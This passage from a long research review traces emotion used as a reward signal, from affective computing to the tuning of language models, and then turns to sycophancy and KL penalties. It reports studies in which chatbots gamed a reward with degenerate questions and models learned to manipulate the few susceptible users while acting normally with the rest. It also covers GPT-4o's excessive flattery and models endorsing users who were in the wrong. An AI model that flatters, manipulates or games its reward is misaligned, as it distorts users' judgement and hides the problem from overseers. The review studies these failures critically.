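This evidence is encouraging but fragile. A method with a true accuracy of 58% would get 19 or more right about 3% of the time, and the researchers also tried several window lengths and kept the best one. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, the examples of frustration came from different children than the other examples, so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the two groups. The most informative signals were mouth fidgeting, head speed and posture, while smiles were among the least informative. The children's clicks supplied the labels, so the researchers still needed explicit feedback to learn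 what the signals meant.

### Four uses of emotion

Research on emotion and learning machines uses similar words for four different things.

- Detection means estimating what a person feels, as in the puzzle study.
- Response means choosing the program's next action in the light of that estimate.
- Simulation means giving the learning program an emotion-like quantity of its own.
- Reward means training the program to bring about certain emotions in people.

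Of the four uses of emotion, only emotion as reward lets a person's reaction determine which behaviour the program learns, so it is the only direct forerunner of preference-based fine-tuning. The other three can be useful without changing the program's objective.

In the puzzle study, when a child clicked either button, the character gave a scripted response, saying that the mind is like a muscle and gets stronger with exercise. In 2002 Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Picard tested a program that responded with sympathetic text to people who had played a computer game designed to frustrate them. These people then chose to keep playing significantly longer than people whose feelings the program had ignored or who could only vent them. The program did not learn from their reactions.

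Dialogue researchers used emotion in a similar way. From 2006, Trung Bui and colleagues at the University of Twente added the user's emotional state to a POMDP that also modelled uncertainty about what the user had said. Their example system gave directions during an emergency. Users under stress make more mistakes, so the system should be more careful when stress seems likely. The resulting policy outperformed three hand-written ones when stress caused errors. But stress was part of the state, like the user's destination, and the system was rewarded for giving the right directions, so calming the user increased the reward only if it helped with the route.

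Joost Broekens's doctoral thesis at Leiden, *Affect and Learning* (2007), covers both simulated emotion and emotion used as reward. In the simulation, a learner's "artificial affect" is its recent average reward minus its long-term average. If a simulated mouse in a maze usually earns 0.5 per step and has lately earned 0.8, its affect is +0.3. The mouse uses this number to decide how much to explore and how much to rely on what it knows, which helped it learn in some tasks. The simulation calculates emotion from reward and involves no person's feelings. When emotion serves as reward, the reward is calculated from the emotion instead.

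Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed simulated emotion in reinforcement learning. They connected it with research on intrinsic motivation (drives such as curiosity that don't depend on an outside reward) and suggested that it could also help people see what state a robot is in. Neither purpose requires the robot to find out what people want.

### Smiling at a robot

In the other part of the thesis, a person watched a simulated robot learn a task while a camera recorded their face and software classified their expression as positive or negative. The robot received the classification as a reward or punishment in addition to the ordinary reward from its surroundings, and learned faster than it did without this feedback.

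The ordinary reward defined the task without the extra one, so the robot could still find the right behaviour if the software misread a face or the observer smiled at the wrong moment. The experiment shows that expressions can speed up learning, but it doesn't show that they can teach a task on their own.

In 2016 Goren Gordon, Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues at MIT used a similar reward with preschool children. A robot called Tega played a language game with each child on a tablet. Software estimated from the child's face how positive and how engaged the child was, and the robot learned which remarks and gestures raised these estimates. The reward did not measure how many words the child learned. Children who played with this robot showed more positive expressions over time than children whose robot did not adapt.

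### Better drawings from facial expressions

Natasha Jaques and other members of Picard's group, with researchers at Google, then used facial expressions to improve a neural network that produces drawings (Jaques, McCleary et al., *Learning via social awareness*, 2018). The network, Sketch RNN, turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing of, for example, a cat or a crab. Different lists produce different drawings of a cat, some barely recognisable.

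In a first test of which expressions went with approval, seven people rated 30 drawings while a webcam recorded their faces. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). Then 28 people looked at 334 drawings without having to rate them. Software measured each expression relative to that person's average, because some people look more cheerful than others at rest.

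One network, in effect a reward model, learned from these reactions to predict the expression that a list of numbers would produce. A second, in effect a policy, learned to alter the lists to improve the predicted expression. Sketch RNN itself stayed unchanged. Between 63 and 69 examples per type of drawing were enough, probably because the networks handled only 128 numbers instead of whole drawings. The altered lists produced cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers.

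In one test, 76 new people saw 536 drawings. The improved drawings produced significantly more amusement and less sadness, while changes in contentment and concentration were in the right direction but not significant. In a separate test, 79 people chose between pairs of drawings, and they preferred the improved version 2,843 times (62%) and the original 1,770 times (38%). The statistical test treated these choices as independent even though each person made dozens of them, so it overstates the certainty. The second test is still more valuable because it asked people what they preferred instead of inferring it from their faces, and a drawing of a smiling cat may make people smile without being a better drawing.

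Jaques and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper and Knox and Stone's work. They present their contribution as replacing deliberate feedback with reactions that people give anyway. They name Gordon's tutor as the closest earlier work and do not cite Broekens.

### Does a smile mean approval?

The drawing study also gave reasons to doubt facial expressions as a training signal. Viewers smiled at the idea of a computer drawing and at their own faces on the webcam, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Expressions also changed as people saw more drawings, with sadness rising and concentration falling, so the same expression could mean something different later in a session.

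In 2011, Mohammed Hoque and Picard compared acted frustration with real frustration that they had provoked. People did not smile in 90% of the acted cases, but they did in 90% of the real ones, even though they reported being very frustrated. Software trained on acted expressions would therefore tend to mistake real frustration for pleasure. Expressions also vary with culture. In an experiment from the early 1970s, Japanese students who watched unpleasant films with an experimenter in the room tended to cover their disgust with a smile more than American students did.

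In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on how often people in a given emotional state make the expected face, how often they make it in other states, and whether the pattern holds across people and cultures. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face alone. Barrett has estimated that less than 30% of angry people scowl. People also scowl when concentrating. Concentration was a bad sign in the drawing study, but someone reading a good explanation of a hard problem may frown too.

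Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued in the same journal issue that most studies had looked for a one-to-one match between a few emotions and a few faces, and that expressions carry much more information than this. In 2021 Cowen and others used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 facial expressions occurred in similar contexts, such as weddings or sports, across 12 world regions, with about 70% of the pattern preserved. This is good evidence against the view that expressions are arbitrary. But the study did not measure what people felt, and the network had learned to label faces from raters in one country, India.

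In 2012, Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Picard addressed the problem of frustrated smiles by measuring how a smile develops over time. Their method distinguished frustrated smiles from delighted ones with 92% accuracy. People who watched the videos of frustrated smiles did worse than chance.

A reward only has to be higher, on average, for behaviour that people prefer, so it doesn't need to identify an emotion. Researchers can learn from data how expressions relate to preferences instead of assuming it. In 2016 Vivek Veeriah, Patrick Pilarski and Richard Sutton had a program learn to interpret a user's face by pairing facial expressions with occasional explicit feedback. In 2020 Yuchen Cui, Brad Knox, Peter Stone and colleagues recorded people's faces as they watched an agent whose rewards were known, and trained a network to estimate those rewards from the faces. The network could then help to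 improve the agent from live reactions.

This is the best reply, but it only works if the errors are mostly random. Suppose good drawings make 50% of viewers smile, while failed ones make 60% smile because they are funny. A learner might not detect the difference with ten viewers, but with ten thousand it will reliably learn to produce failures. More data reduces random noise but makes a systematic error more damaging. Over-optimisation can also create such errors by steering the policy away from the examples on which researchers checked what a smile meant. Barrett's objection is therefore strong against a fixed mapping from facial expressions to emotions, but weaker against a signal that researchers keep checking against people's stated preferences.

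### Chatbots that learned to be cheerful

Text also contains emotional signals, which can be collected without a camera. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies. They then calculated rewards from what people had typed. One reward was based on sentiment, or how positive a message was, as scored by a neural network that predicts which of 64 emojis suits the message. Others measured laughter (occurrences of "ha"), the number of words in the user's response and the length of the conversation. The chatbot also earned rewards for staying on topic and asking questions.

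Most of these rewards apply to a single reply, so credit is easier to assign than with a rating of the whole chat. The researchers spread the reward for conversation length across replies, giving the most credit to the latest. With their discount factor of 0.5, the last reply in a ten-reply chat would get 10 points, the one before it 5 and the one before that 2.5.

The chatbots learned only from the recorded chats, so the researchers could inspect them before anyone talked to them. Without a KL penalty, a chatbot exploited the reward for questions by asking one in every reply and always using the maximum length. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the chatbots stayed fairly intelligible and became polite, supportive and cheerful.

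Ninety paid users then rated the chatbots. Among those trained on a single reward, the one trained on users' sentiment was rated highest for quality, at 2.47 out of 7. One trained on users' clicks on "like" and "dislike" arrows got 2.14. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals scale better, because users rarely clicked even when told to. But the margins of error on these two ratings overlap, and training did not raise quality ratings above those of the original model.

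A second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), made this problem clearer. Jaques, Shen and colleagues collected 46,061 pairs of messages and replies, compared 30 possible rewards with users' clicks, and kept the rewards that were higher for replies people had liked. Conversation length, which they had rewarded in 2019, failed this test. Eighty new users rated the chatbots on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. In the table, "positive reactions" combines signals from users' messages and is measured in standard deviations from the average.

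| Chatbot | Quality (1 to 7) | Sum of five ratings (5 to 35) | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.65 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Trained with KL penalty, first version | 2.23 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Trained with KL penalty, second version | 1.98 | 11.30 | 0.25 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 1.30 | 8.70 | 0.01 |

The chatbot that drew the most positive reactions had lower ratings than the original model on all five scales. People rated the trained system directly, which nobody did in El Asri and colleagues' scheduling experiment, so the gap between the reward and people's judgement is clear. The cause of the gap is less certain. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small data set limited the chatbots to a few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. The trained chatbots did repeat themselves much more, but a bad reward would also have this effect.

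Some of the positive sentiment may also have been politeness. In one example, a chatbot wishes the user a great day, and the user replies "oh thank you that's very sweet of you". This reply is counted as a success under the sentiment score, but most people would thank a stranger for a kind remark even if they didn't find the conversation any good.

The advantage of implicit over explicit feedback had also nearly disappeared. The chatbot trained on users' sentiment scored 2.60 for quality, and the one trained on clicks scored 2.53. The sum of the five ratings was slightly higher for the chatbot trained on clicks. The highest sum for any single reward, 15.48, came from training the chatbot not to repeat itself, which involves no emotion. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that they had not found a reward that improved overall ratings.

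### Emotion scores from simulated users

Tencent researchers have since replaced human users with simulated ones. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give emotional support to users played by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator generates the user's thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

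They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. On 100 new scenarios, its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chat, which was not part of its training, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. Its mathematics scores hardly changed. The model learned to praise users and put their feelings into words, and it seldom gave advice.

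The reward used by Wang and colleagues is a language model's estimate of how an imaginary user would feel. They call it verifiable because it follows from explicit reasoning about the user's character and situation. However, the estimate isn't checked against a known correct answer, as a solution to a mathematical problem can be. People can read the reasoning behind the score, but it doesn't show whether a real person would agree.

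The main results also come from the simulator that supplied the training reward, a practice that Schatzmann and colleagues criticised in 2005. In a partial check with simulated users who were more reserved and harder to please, the best model's score dropped to 59.6. Training with these users produced a score of only 44.7 on the same test, perhaps because they gave a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. Some simulated users also believe they did nothing wrong and want the other person to agree, so the model can earn a high reward by taking their side whatever happened.

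Wang and colleagues cite none of Picard, Broekens, Jaques or Christiano. They present their framework as the first reinforcement learning framework with verifiable emotion rewards, which may be true of that exact combination. But Jaques and her colleagues had trained chatbots on users' sentiment six years earlier, and their 2019 paper cited HappyBot, a chatbot that Jamin Shin and colleagues trained for empathy using predicted user sentiment. Wang and colleagues trace their method to a simulator built to evaluate language models and to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Nothing in their paper suggests that the method derives from the earlier work on emotion as reward.

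Other dialogue researchers cite Jaques's papers. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (2023), on learning rewards for task-oriented dialogue, cites the 2020 study, and *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) cites the 2019 one.

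## Early warnings about machines that please their users

A system that learns from approval, smiles or friendly messages may learn to please people instead of helping them. Long before anyone trained a language model on such signals, a few researchers noticed how readily people confide in a program that seems to listen, and how much they like one that praises or comforts them. Some considered this a danger, while others drew useful advice for designers from it.

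### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. It conversed by typewriter, and its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. The program searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and fitted some of the pieces into a stock reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). If someone typed "You are very helpful", the keyword was "you", and ELIZA could answer "What makes you think I am very helpful". If it found no keyword, it said something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

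Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. People therefore keep their "sense of being heard and understood", although they supply the understanding themselves. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user remarks that ELIZA doesn't argue with her.

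Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He gave no numbers but suggested experiments that could produce some. His main worry was that if such a simple program could seem to understand, people might also credit it with judgement it didn't have. He saw "a certain danger" in this because people were starting to base important decisions on what computers printed out.

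The better-known stories about ELIZA come from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording people's conversations, they accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He was also alarmed that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. ELIZA didn't flatter its users, except perhaps by appearing attentive. The stories show that some people confided in a program they knew to be a program, but not how common this was or whether it harmed them.

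### Flattery in the laboratory

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford argued that people respond to computers and other media much as they respond to other people. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) collects 35 studies in support of this. As Johnson and Gardner (2005) describe in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, Reeves and Nass took a finding from social psychology, such as "people like people who flatter them", replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the original experiment again.

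In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon told half of 56 students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer they were working with. The computer gave everyone the same information, but these students rated it more highly than the others did and changed their answers more to match it. The researchers stressed that people behave this way even though they know a machine doesn't warrant it.

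Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, applied the recipe to flattery. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback:

- sincere praise
- flattery, meaning praise that they knew had no connection with how well they had done
- generic feedback

The flattered group reported a better mood than people who got generic feedback, and rated their own performance, the interaction, and the computer more highly. People who received sincere praise responded in much the same way.

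The result is striking, but with about 14 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation, and significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. The evidence that flattery and sincere praise had similar effects is weaker still, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a later book by Nass and Corina Yen, attributes the result to people simply accepting the compliments and concluding that they had done well. An inflated opinion of one's own work could lead to bad decisions, but the experiment measured only what people reported.

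Fogg and Nass (1997) measured behaviour in a second experiment, reported in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*. People gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one, and they worked longer and better when helping it.

Fogg and Nass conclude in their abstract only that their findings may have significant implications for design, although their title sounds like a warning. Some designers took the findings as encouragement. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a 2017 review of animated health advisers, lists people's preference for flattering computers among the findings that field builds on.

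### Attempts to repeat the findings

Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles repeated the flattery experiment in 2004. Johnson and Gardner recount that only people with a lot of computer experience responded to the computer's flattery as they would to a person's. Most computer users the researchers had surveyed expected the opposite, since experienced users should be the most aware that a computer is only a tool. The effect is less convincing because it appeared in only one group, but it suggests that familiarity with computers gives little protection against flattery.

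Mishra (2024), in *AI’s Honey Trap*, recalls a related experiment, published in 2006, in which a computer praised or criticised people for their work on easy or hard tasks. When a human teacher praises someone for an easy task, people often infer that the teacher thinks that person has little ability. Mishra's participants seldom made this inference about the computer and took its praise at face value. Flattery from a computer is therefore more effective in one respect than flattery from a person, because people don't look for a motive behind it.

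The broader theory has held up less well. One of its founding experiments, from 1994, found that people rated a computer tutor more favourably if the same computer asked for the rating, as if they wanted to be polite. The average ratings were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one, with ten people in each condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. She suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. She also mentions that today's participants may assume all computers share data, and so were polite to both.

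In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people converse with a computer program, and those who believed they were talking to a person behaved differently from those who did not. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards people.

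None of these later studies retested flattery. The flattery result could hold even if the theory is wrong, because people can enjoy a compliment without feeling any obligation to the person or machine that gave it.

### Sympathy that kept people playing

The frustration experiment by Picard's group, mentioned earlier, was also an early measurement of how comfort from a program affects people's behaviour. Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, offered 70 people a chance to win $100 for testing a web game. In half of the first games, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on. People then filled in an on-screen questionnaire that left out their feelings, let them describe those feelings, or gave sympathetic responses to them.

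The sympathetic version asked how frustrated the player was and tailored its reply to the answer. It might say that this must feel lousy, check whether it had understood correctly, and apologise for the computer's part in "a crummy experience". Everyone then had to play a version without delays for at least three minutes, and could continue for up to 20. The researchers took extra playing time as a sign of relief, because they had deliberately made the game boring and players gained nothing by continuing.

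People who received sympathy played longer even if their first game had run smoothly, so the sympathy probably did something besides make up for the delays. Klein and colleagues considered whether people played longer because the sympathy annoyed them, but these players did not report more irritation.

Playing time doesn't show whether a computer has comforted people or persuaded them to stay. A person who spends ten extra minutes on a dull game may feel better, or may feel some obligation to a computer that has just apologised. Companies now call a similar measure "engagement" and often try to maximise it. Klein and colleagues recognised the problem in the longer version of their paper, published in 2002, where they describe people staying longer with the system that had frustrated them and discuss how others might misuse the method.

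That experiment lasted less than an hour. Picard (2005) presented long-term interaction as the next problem, and the "relational agent", a program that tries to build a lasting relationship with its user, as a possible solution. The same year, Timothy Bickmore and Picard published a test of the first such agent. They asked 101 people to use an exercise program every day for a month. Some talked to Laura, an animated adviser that made small talk and expressed empathy. Others had an adviser that gave the same help without trying to build a relationship.

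Even after four weeks, people respected, liked and trusted the relational version of the adviser more and were significantly more willing to continue with it, so its appeal outlasted the first few days of novelty. But they did not exercise significantly more, which was the change they had come to make.

### What Picard's group said about manipulation

Some affective computing researchers wanted to meet needs that other software ignored. In *Computers that recognise and respond to user emotion*, Picard and Klein (2002) argued that designers should count emotional and social needs among users' needs, and also set out objections to doing so. In *Support for Human Emotional Needs in Human-Computer Interaction*, Klein, Picard and Riseberg wrote that technology should never replace contact between people but might help "fill in gaps" for those who lack it. But a program that fills those gaps well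 may also give a person less reason to look for company.

In 2000 Picard wrote that computers could manipulate customers' feelings, but she doubted that it would work repeatedly. A customer service agent who keeps sympathising but never solves the problem soon loses the customer's trust, and she expected the same of a computer. However, she thought that support from a program in the role of a friend might remain effective even if it solved nothing. She considered such a program far from ready for commercial use.

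Picard also reported a large computer company's finding that customers who had a problem and received good support were more likely to buy again than customers who had no problem. This disturbed her because it could encourage companies to sell unfinished products and soothe the buyers afterwards.

Her main safeguard was to keep the user in control. One of her group's systems used listeners' skin conductance to choose music, and it tried to make them livelier only at their request. To protect privacy, Carson Reynolds and Picard proposed "ethical contracts" in 2004, which state what emotions a system detects, who can see the results and how they may use them. Participants in their study judged systems with such a contract significantly more respectful of privacy. In 2016, Privacy International's *Affective computing provides new frontier in user manipulation* described similar concerns about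 household devices that might sense their owners' feelings and use subtle cues to influence them.

Consent of this kind protects people best from sensors, because a contract can state what a sensor is for. It protects them less well from flattery, since a person can agree to talk to a chatbot without noticing that its praise affects their judgement. Fogg and Nass's participants responded to praise even though they knew it was empty.

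### Liking, learning and harm

The worry about flattering chatbots combines the claims that people like flattery from machines, that a system trained for approval will learn to flatter, and that this harms people.

The early work supports the first claim fairly well. It didn't test the second, because ELIZA, the flattering computer, the sympathetic questionnaire and Laura used rules or lines written by people and did not learn from approval. Weizenbaum and Picard raised the possibility of harm, but neither measured it. Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) provide some indirect evidence in *Criticism or Praise?*. They found that people who received written criticism from a computer reported more motivation and remembered more. If people prefer praise but learn more from criticism, a program that maximises their approval will teach them less.

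The second claim follows from the first if the people giving feedback can't always tell agreement from accuracy. Suppose a user states a common misconception, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees while 40% prefer one that corrects it. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores agreement about 0.41 higher than correction. Maximising this reward minus a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the original model's odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/β). If the original model agreed half the time and β is 0.1, the tuned model agrees about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred agreement.

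### Evidence from language models

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models questions and a short biography of the person asking. The largest models chose the answer that matched the person's apparent views more than 90% of the time on some topics. They did so about as often before preference-based fine-tuning as after, so the tendency can also come from imitating human text.

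Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined human preference data in 2023. In about 15,000 comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. For the hardest misconceptions, people sometimes chose a persuasive answer that confirmed the mistake over a correct one. Optimising answers against a reward model increased some kinds of flattery and reduced others. Preference data therefore contains an incentive to flatter, but also competing incentives, such as a preference for true answers.

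In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the problem more cleanly by training language models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models learned manipulative behaviour. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to it, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest, so the problem would be hard to detect in results averaged across users. The users were also language models, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so with people.

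On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become excessively flattering. By the company's account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

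OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the positive numbers. The company had every reason to understand what happened, so its account is good evidence for the second claim. But the account doesn't show how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

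Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) argues that companies decide whether chatbots flatter people, and that nothing about the technology makes them do it. The GPT-4o episode supports part of this, since OpenAI chose the rewards and released the model, and could undo both. But nobody there seems to have decided that the model should flatter users that much. A company can produce flattery unintentionally by choosing a reward that flattery happens to increase.

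### Does it harm people?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the most direct evidence on harm so far. They tested 11 models on questions about personal matters and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

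They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

| Effect of the supportive version, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute, first study | Imagined dispute, second study | Real conflict |
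|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. People therefore preferred the chatbot that did worse on the outcome the researchers cared about, and optimising for approval does damage when the two conflict in this way.

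One of the experiments also tested the old question of whether flattery works only if people treat a computer as a person. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People rated the supposed human more highly, but the supportive reply influenced their judgement about equally in both cases. A warmer, more human tone didn't significantly change that influence either. Flattery therefore seems to work even when people don't have the illusion that worried Weizenbaum.

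The experiments leave some doubt about the size of the harm. They compared support with criticism and had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Criticism may therefore have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The main measures were also intentions that participants reported just after a single exchange. Still, the effects were consistent across the three studies, and the participants were not particularly vulnerable.

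The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. They trusted it more when it adopted their opinions in a neutral tone, but when it also complimented them, they found it less genuine and trusted it less. Training for approval would probably produce the neutral style, which is harder to notice than open praise.

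### Emotional reliance

In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a modern counterpart to Bickmore and Picard's month-long study of an exercise adviser. They assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, with text or voice and with personal or impersonal topics. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with others. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

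OpenAI estimated later that year that about 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. When the company replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. Laura's users had similarly wanted to keep working with her, but in this case the company had a financial reason to agree.

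Some companion apps go further and respond to a goodbye with an emotional appeal or a hint that there is more to tell. Researchers found in 2025 that such replies were common and delayed people's departure. Companies could now earn money from extra time like the added minutes of play that Klein and colleagues reported. Picard's exception for a virtual friend has also proved more relevant than her general expectation that customers would see through empty sympathy.

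### Few links to the earlier work

The early studies were closely connected. Klein and colleagues cite Reeves and Nass. Nass was also a reader of Klein's thesis, *Computer Response to User Frustration*, along with Youngme Moon and Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who later became a prominent critic of machines that offer companionship.

The connection with research on language models is much weaker. The main reference list in Cheng and colleagues' paper includes a 1982 dissertation by Leo Quintanar on the computer as a "social stimulus", but nothing by Weizenbaum, Reeves, Nass, Fogg or Picard. Perez and colleagues took the word "sycophancy" from a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra about how training on human approval could go wrong, so its appearance in Fogg and Nass's title is probably a coincidence. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) does trace the idea further back, to research on flattery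 and ingratiation between people. Mishra himself makes the link to computers, citing his 2006 results as a reason not to be surprised that people like praise from chatbots.

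## Keeping a tuned sequence model close to the original

A language model trained to earn high scores can drift towards flattery or anything else that scores well. A penalty for departing from the original model helps limit this drift, but most researchers who trained text generators on scores in 2015 and 2016 did not use one. They trained a model first to imitate human text and then to earn a high score, and they needed other ways to keep the second stage of training from undoing the first.

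### Training text generators on a score

A text generator normally learns by predicting each next word of a human-written text. In training, it sees the correct earlier words, but when it writes on its own, it has to continue from the words it chose. One mistake can therefore put it in a situation it never met in training, where it is likely to make more. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this exposure bias. They also objected that developers did not train models on the scores they used to judge finished texts, such as BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

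Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook treated each word as an action and the score of the finished text as the reward. They used REINFORCE, a learning rule that compares the score of a text the model has written with the expected score. If the text scores higher than expected, the rule makes each word in it more probable in its context, and if it scores lower, less probable. This never worked from a random start, because the model had about 10,000 words to choose from at each position. A model that has already learned to predict words chooses, in effect, from only about 50.

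Their method, MIXER, therefore starts with ordinary training. It then applies the reward to only the last two or three words of each text and keeps training the model to predict the earlier ones. In each later round the reward covers a few more words, until it covers the whole text. For German-English translation, this raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human text, from 17.7 to 20.7. For headlines, it raised ROUGE, a similar measure, from 13.0 to 16.2. But the headline model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of only 5.8, compared with 8.2 for the model trained only to predict words.

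Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a critic to estimate the value of each possible next word. The critic could see the correct answer, much like the one in SWEET-RL nine years later. They found that the model tended to put nearly all its probability on one word, after which it stopped learning. Continuing some ordinary prediction training alongside the reward training helped. On one test of restoring garbled text, the character error rate was 17.8% with prediction training alone, 17.2% with reward training alone and 16.65% with both.

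*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a similar mixture. After ordinary training, Google's researchers maximised the average score of the model's translations plus 0.017 times the log-probability of the human translation. On English-French development data, this raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 when the output was chosen without corrections for sentence length and missing content. With the best corrections, BLEU rose only from 31.4 to 32.2, so the model had partly learned to do what the corrections already did. People rated the translations about the same before and after training on the score.

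Chatbots trained on film subtitles too often answered "I don't know", which fits almost any question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two simulated speakers talk to each other and rewarded their replies with three hand-written formulas. One penalised replies that were likely to draw one of eight dull answers, and another penalised speakers for repeating their own previous turn. The third, which had half the total weight, measured how well the reply fitted the conversation, partly by its probability under the original model.

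Simulated conversations now lasted an average of 4.5 turns before becoming dull or repetitive, compared with 2.7 for the model trained by imitation alone. Judges preferred whole conversations from the new model to those from a stronger baseline in 72% of cases and preferred the baseline in 12%. For single replies, they preferred the new model in only 40% of cases and the baseline in 36%. Some conversations still became repetitive, with the speakers asking each other's name and age over and over. Li and colleagues concluded that hand-written rewards could not cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards from people would be better.

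### Why the original gets lost

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) objected that reinforcement learning overwrote the original policy in earlier systems of this kind. Those systems started from a model trained by imitation, but little in the reinforcement learning objective preserved what the model had learned.

Suppose a model writes one of three replies with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the replies earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The average reward starts at 0.4 and reaches its maximum of 2 when the model always writes the third reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. For example, a chatbot asked for a joke would learn to tell everyone the best one. They accept that a single good output may be enough for a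 translation or a summary, but a model that keeps its full range of outputs also keeps a measure of its own uncertainty.

The prediction training that Bahdanau's team and Google kept in the mixture helps prevent collapse. However, it needs human-written answers, and it applies to those answers rather than to the new texts the model produces while exploring.

### Staying near recorded dialogues

Henderson, Lemon and Georgila faced a stricter version of the problem in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data* (2005), because they wanted to learn a policy without collecting new dialogues. They used the same 697 travel-booking dialogues that Schatzmann and colleagues used to fit their simulators that year. Their policy had to choose among 70 actions in states described by 291 features.

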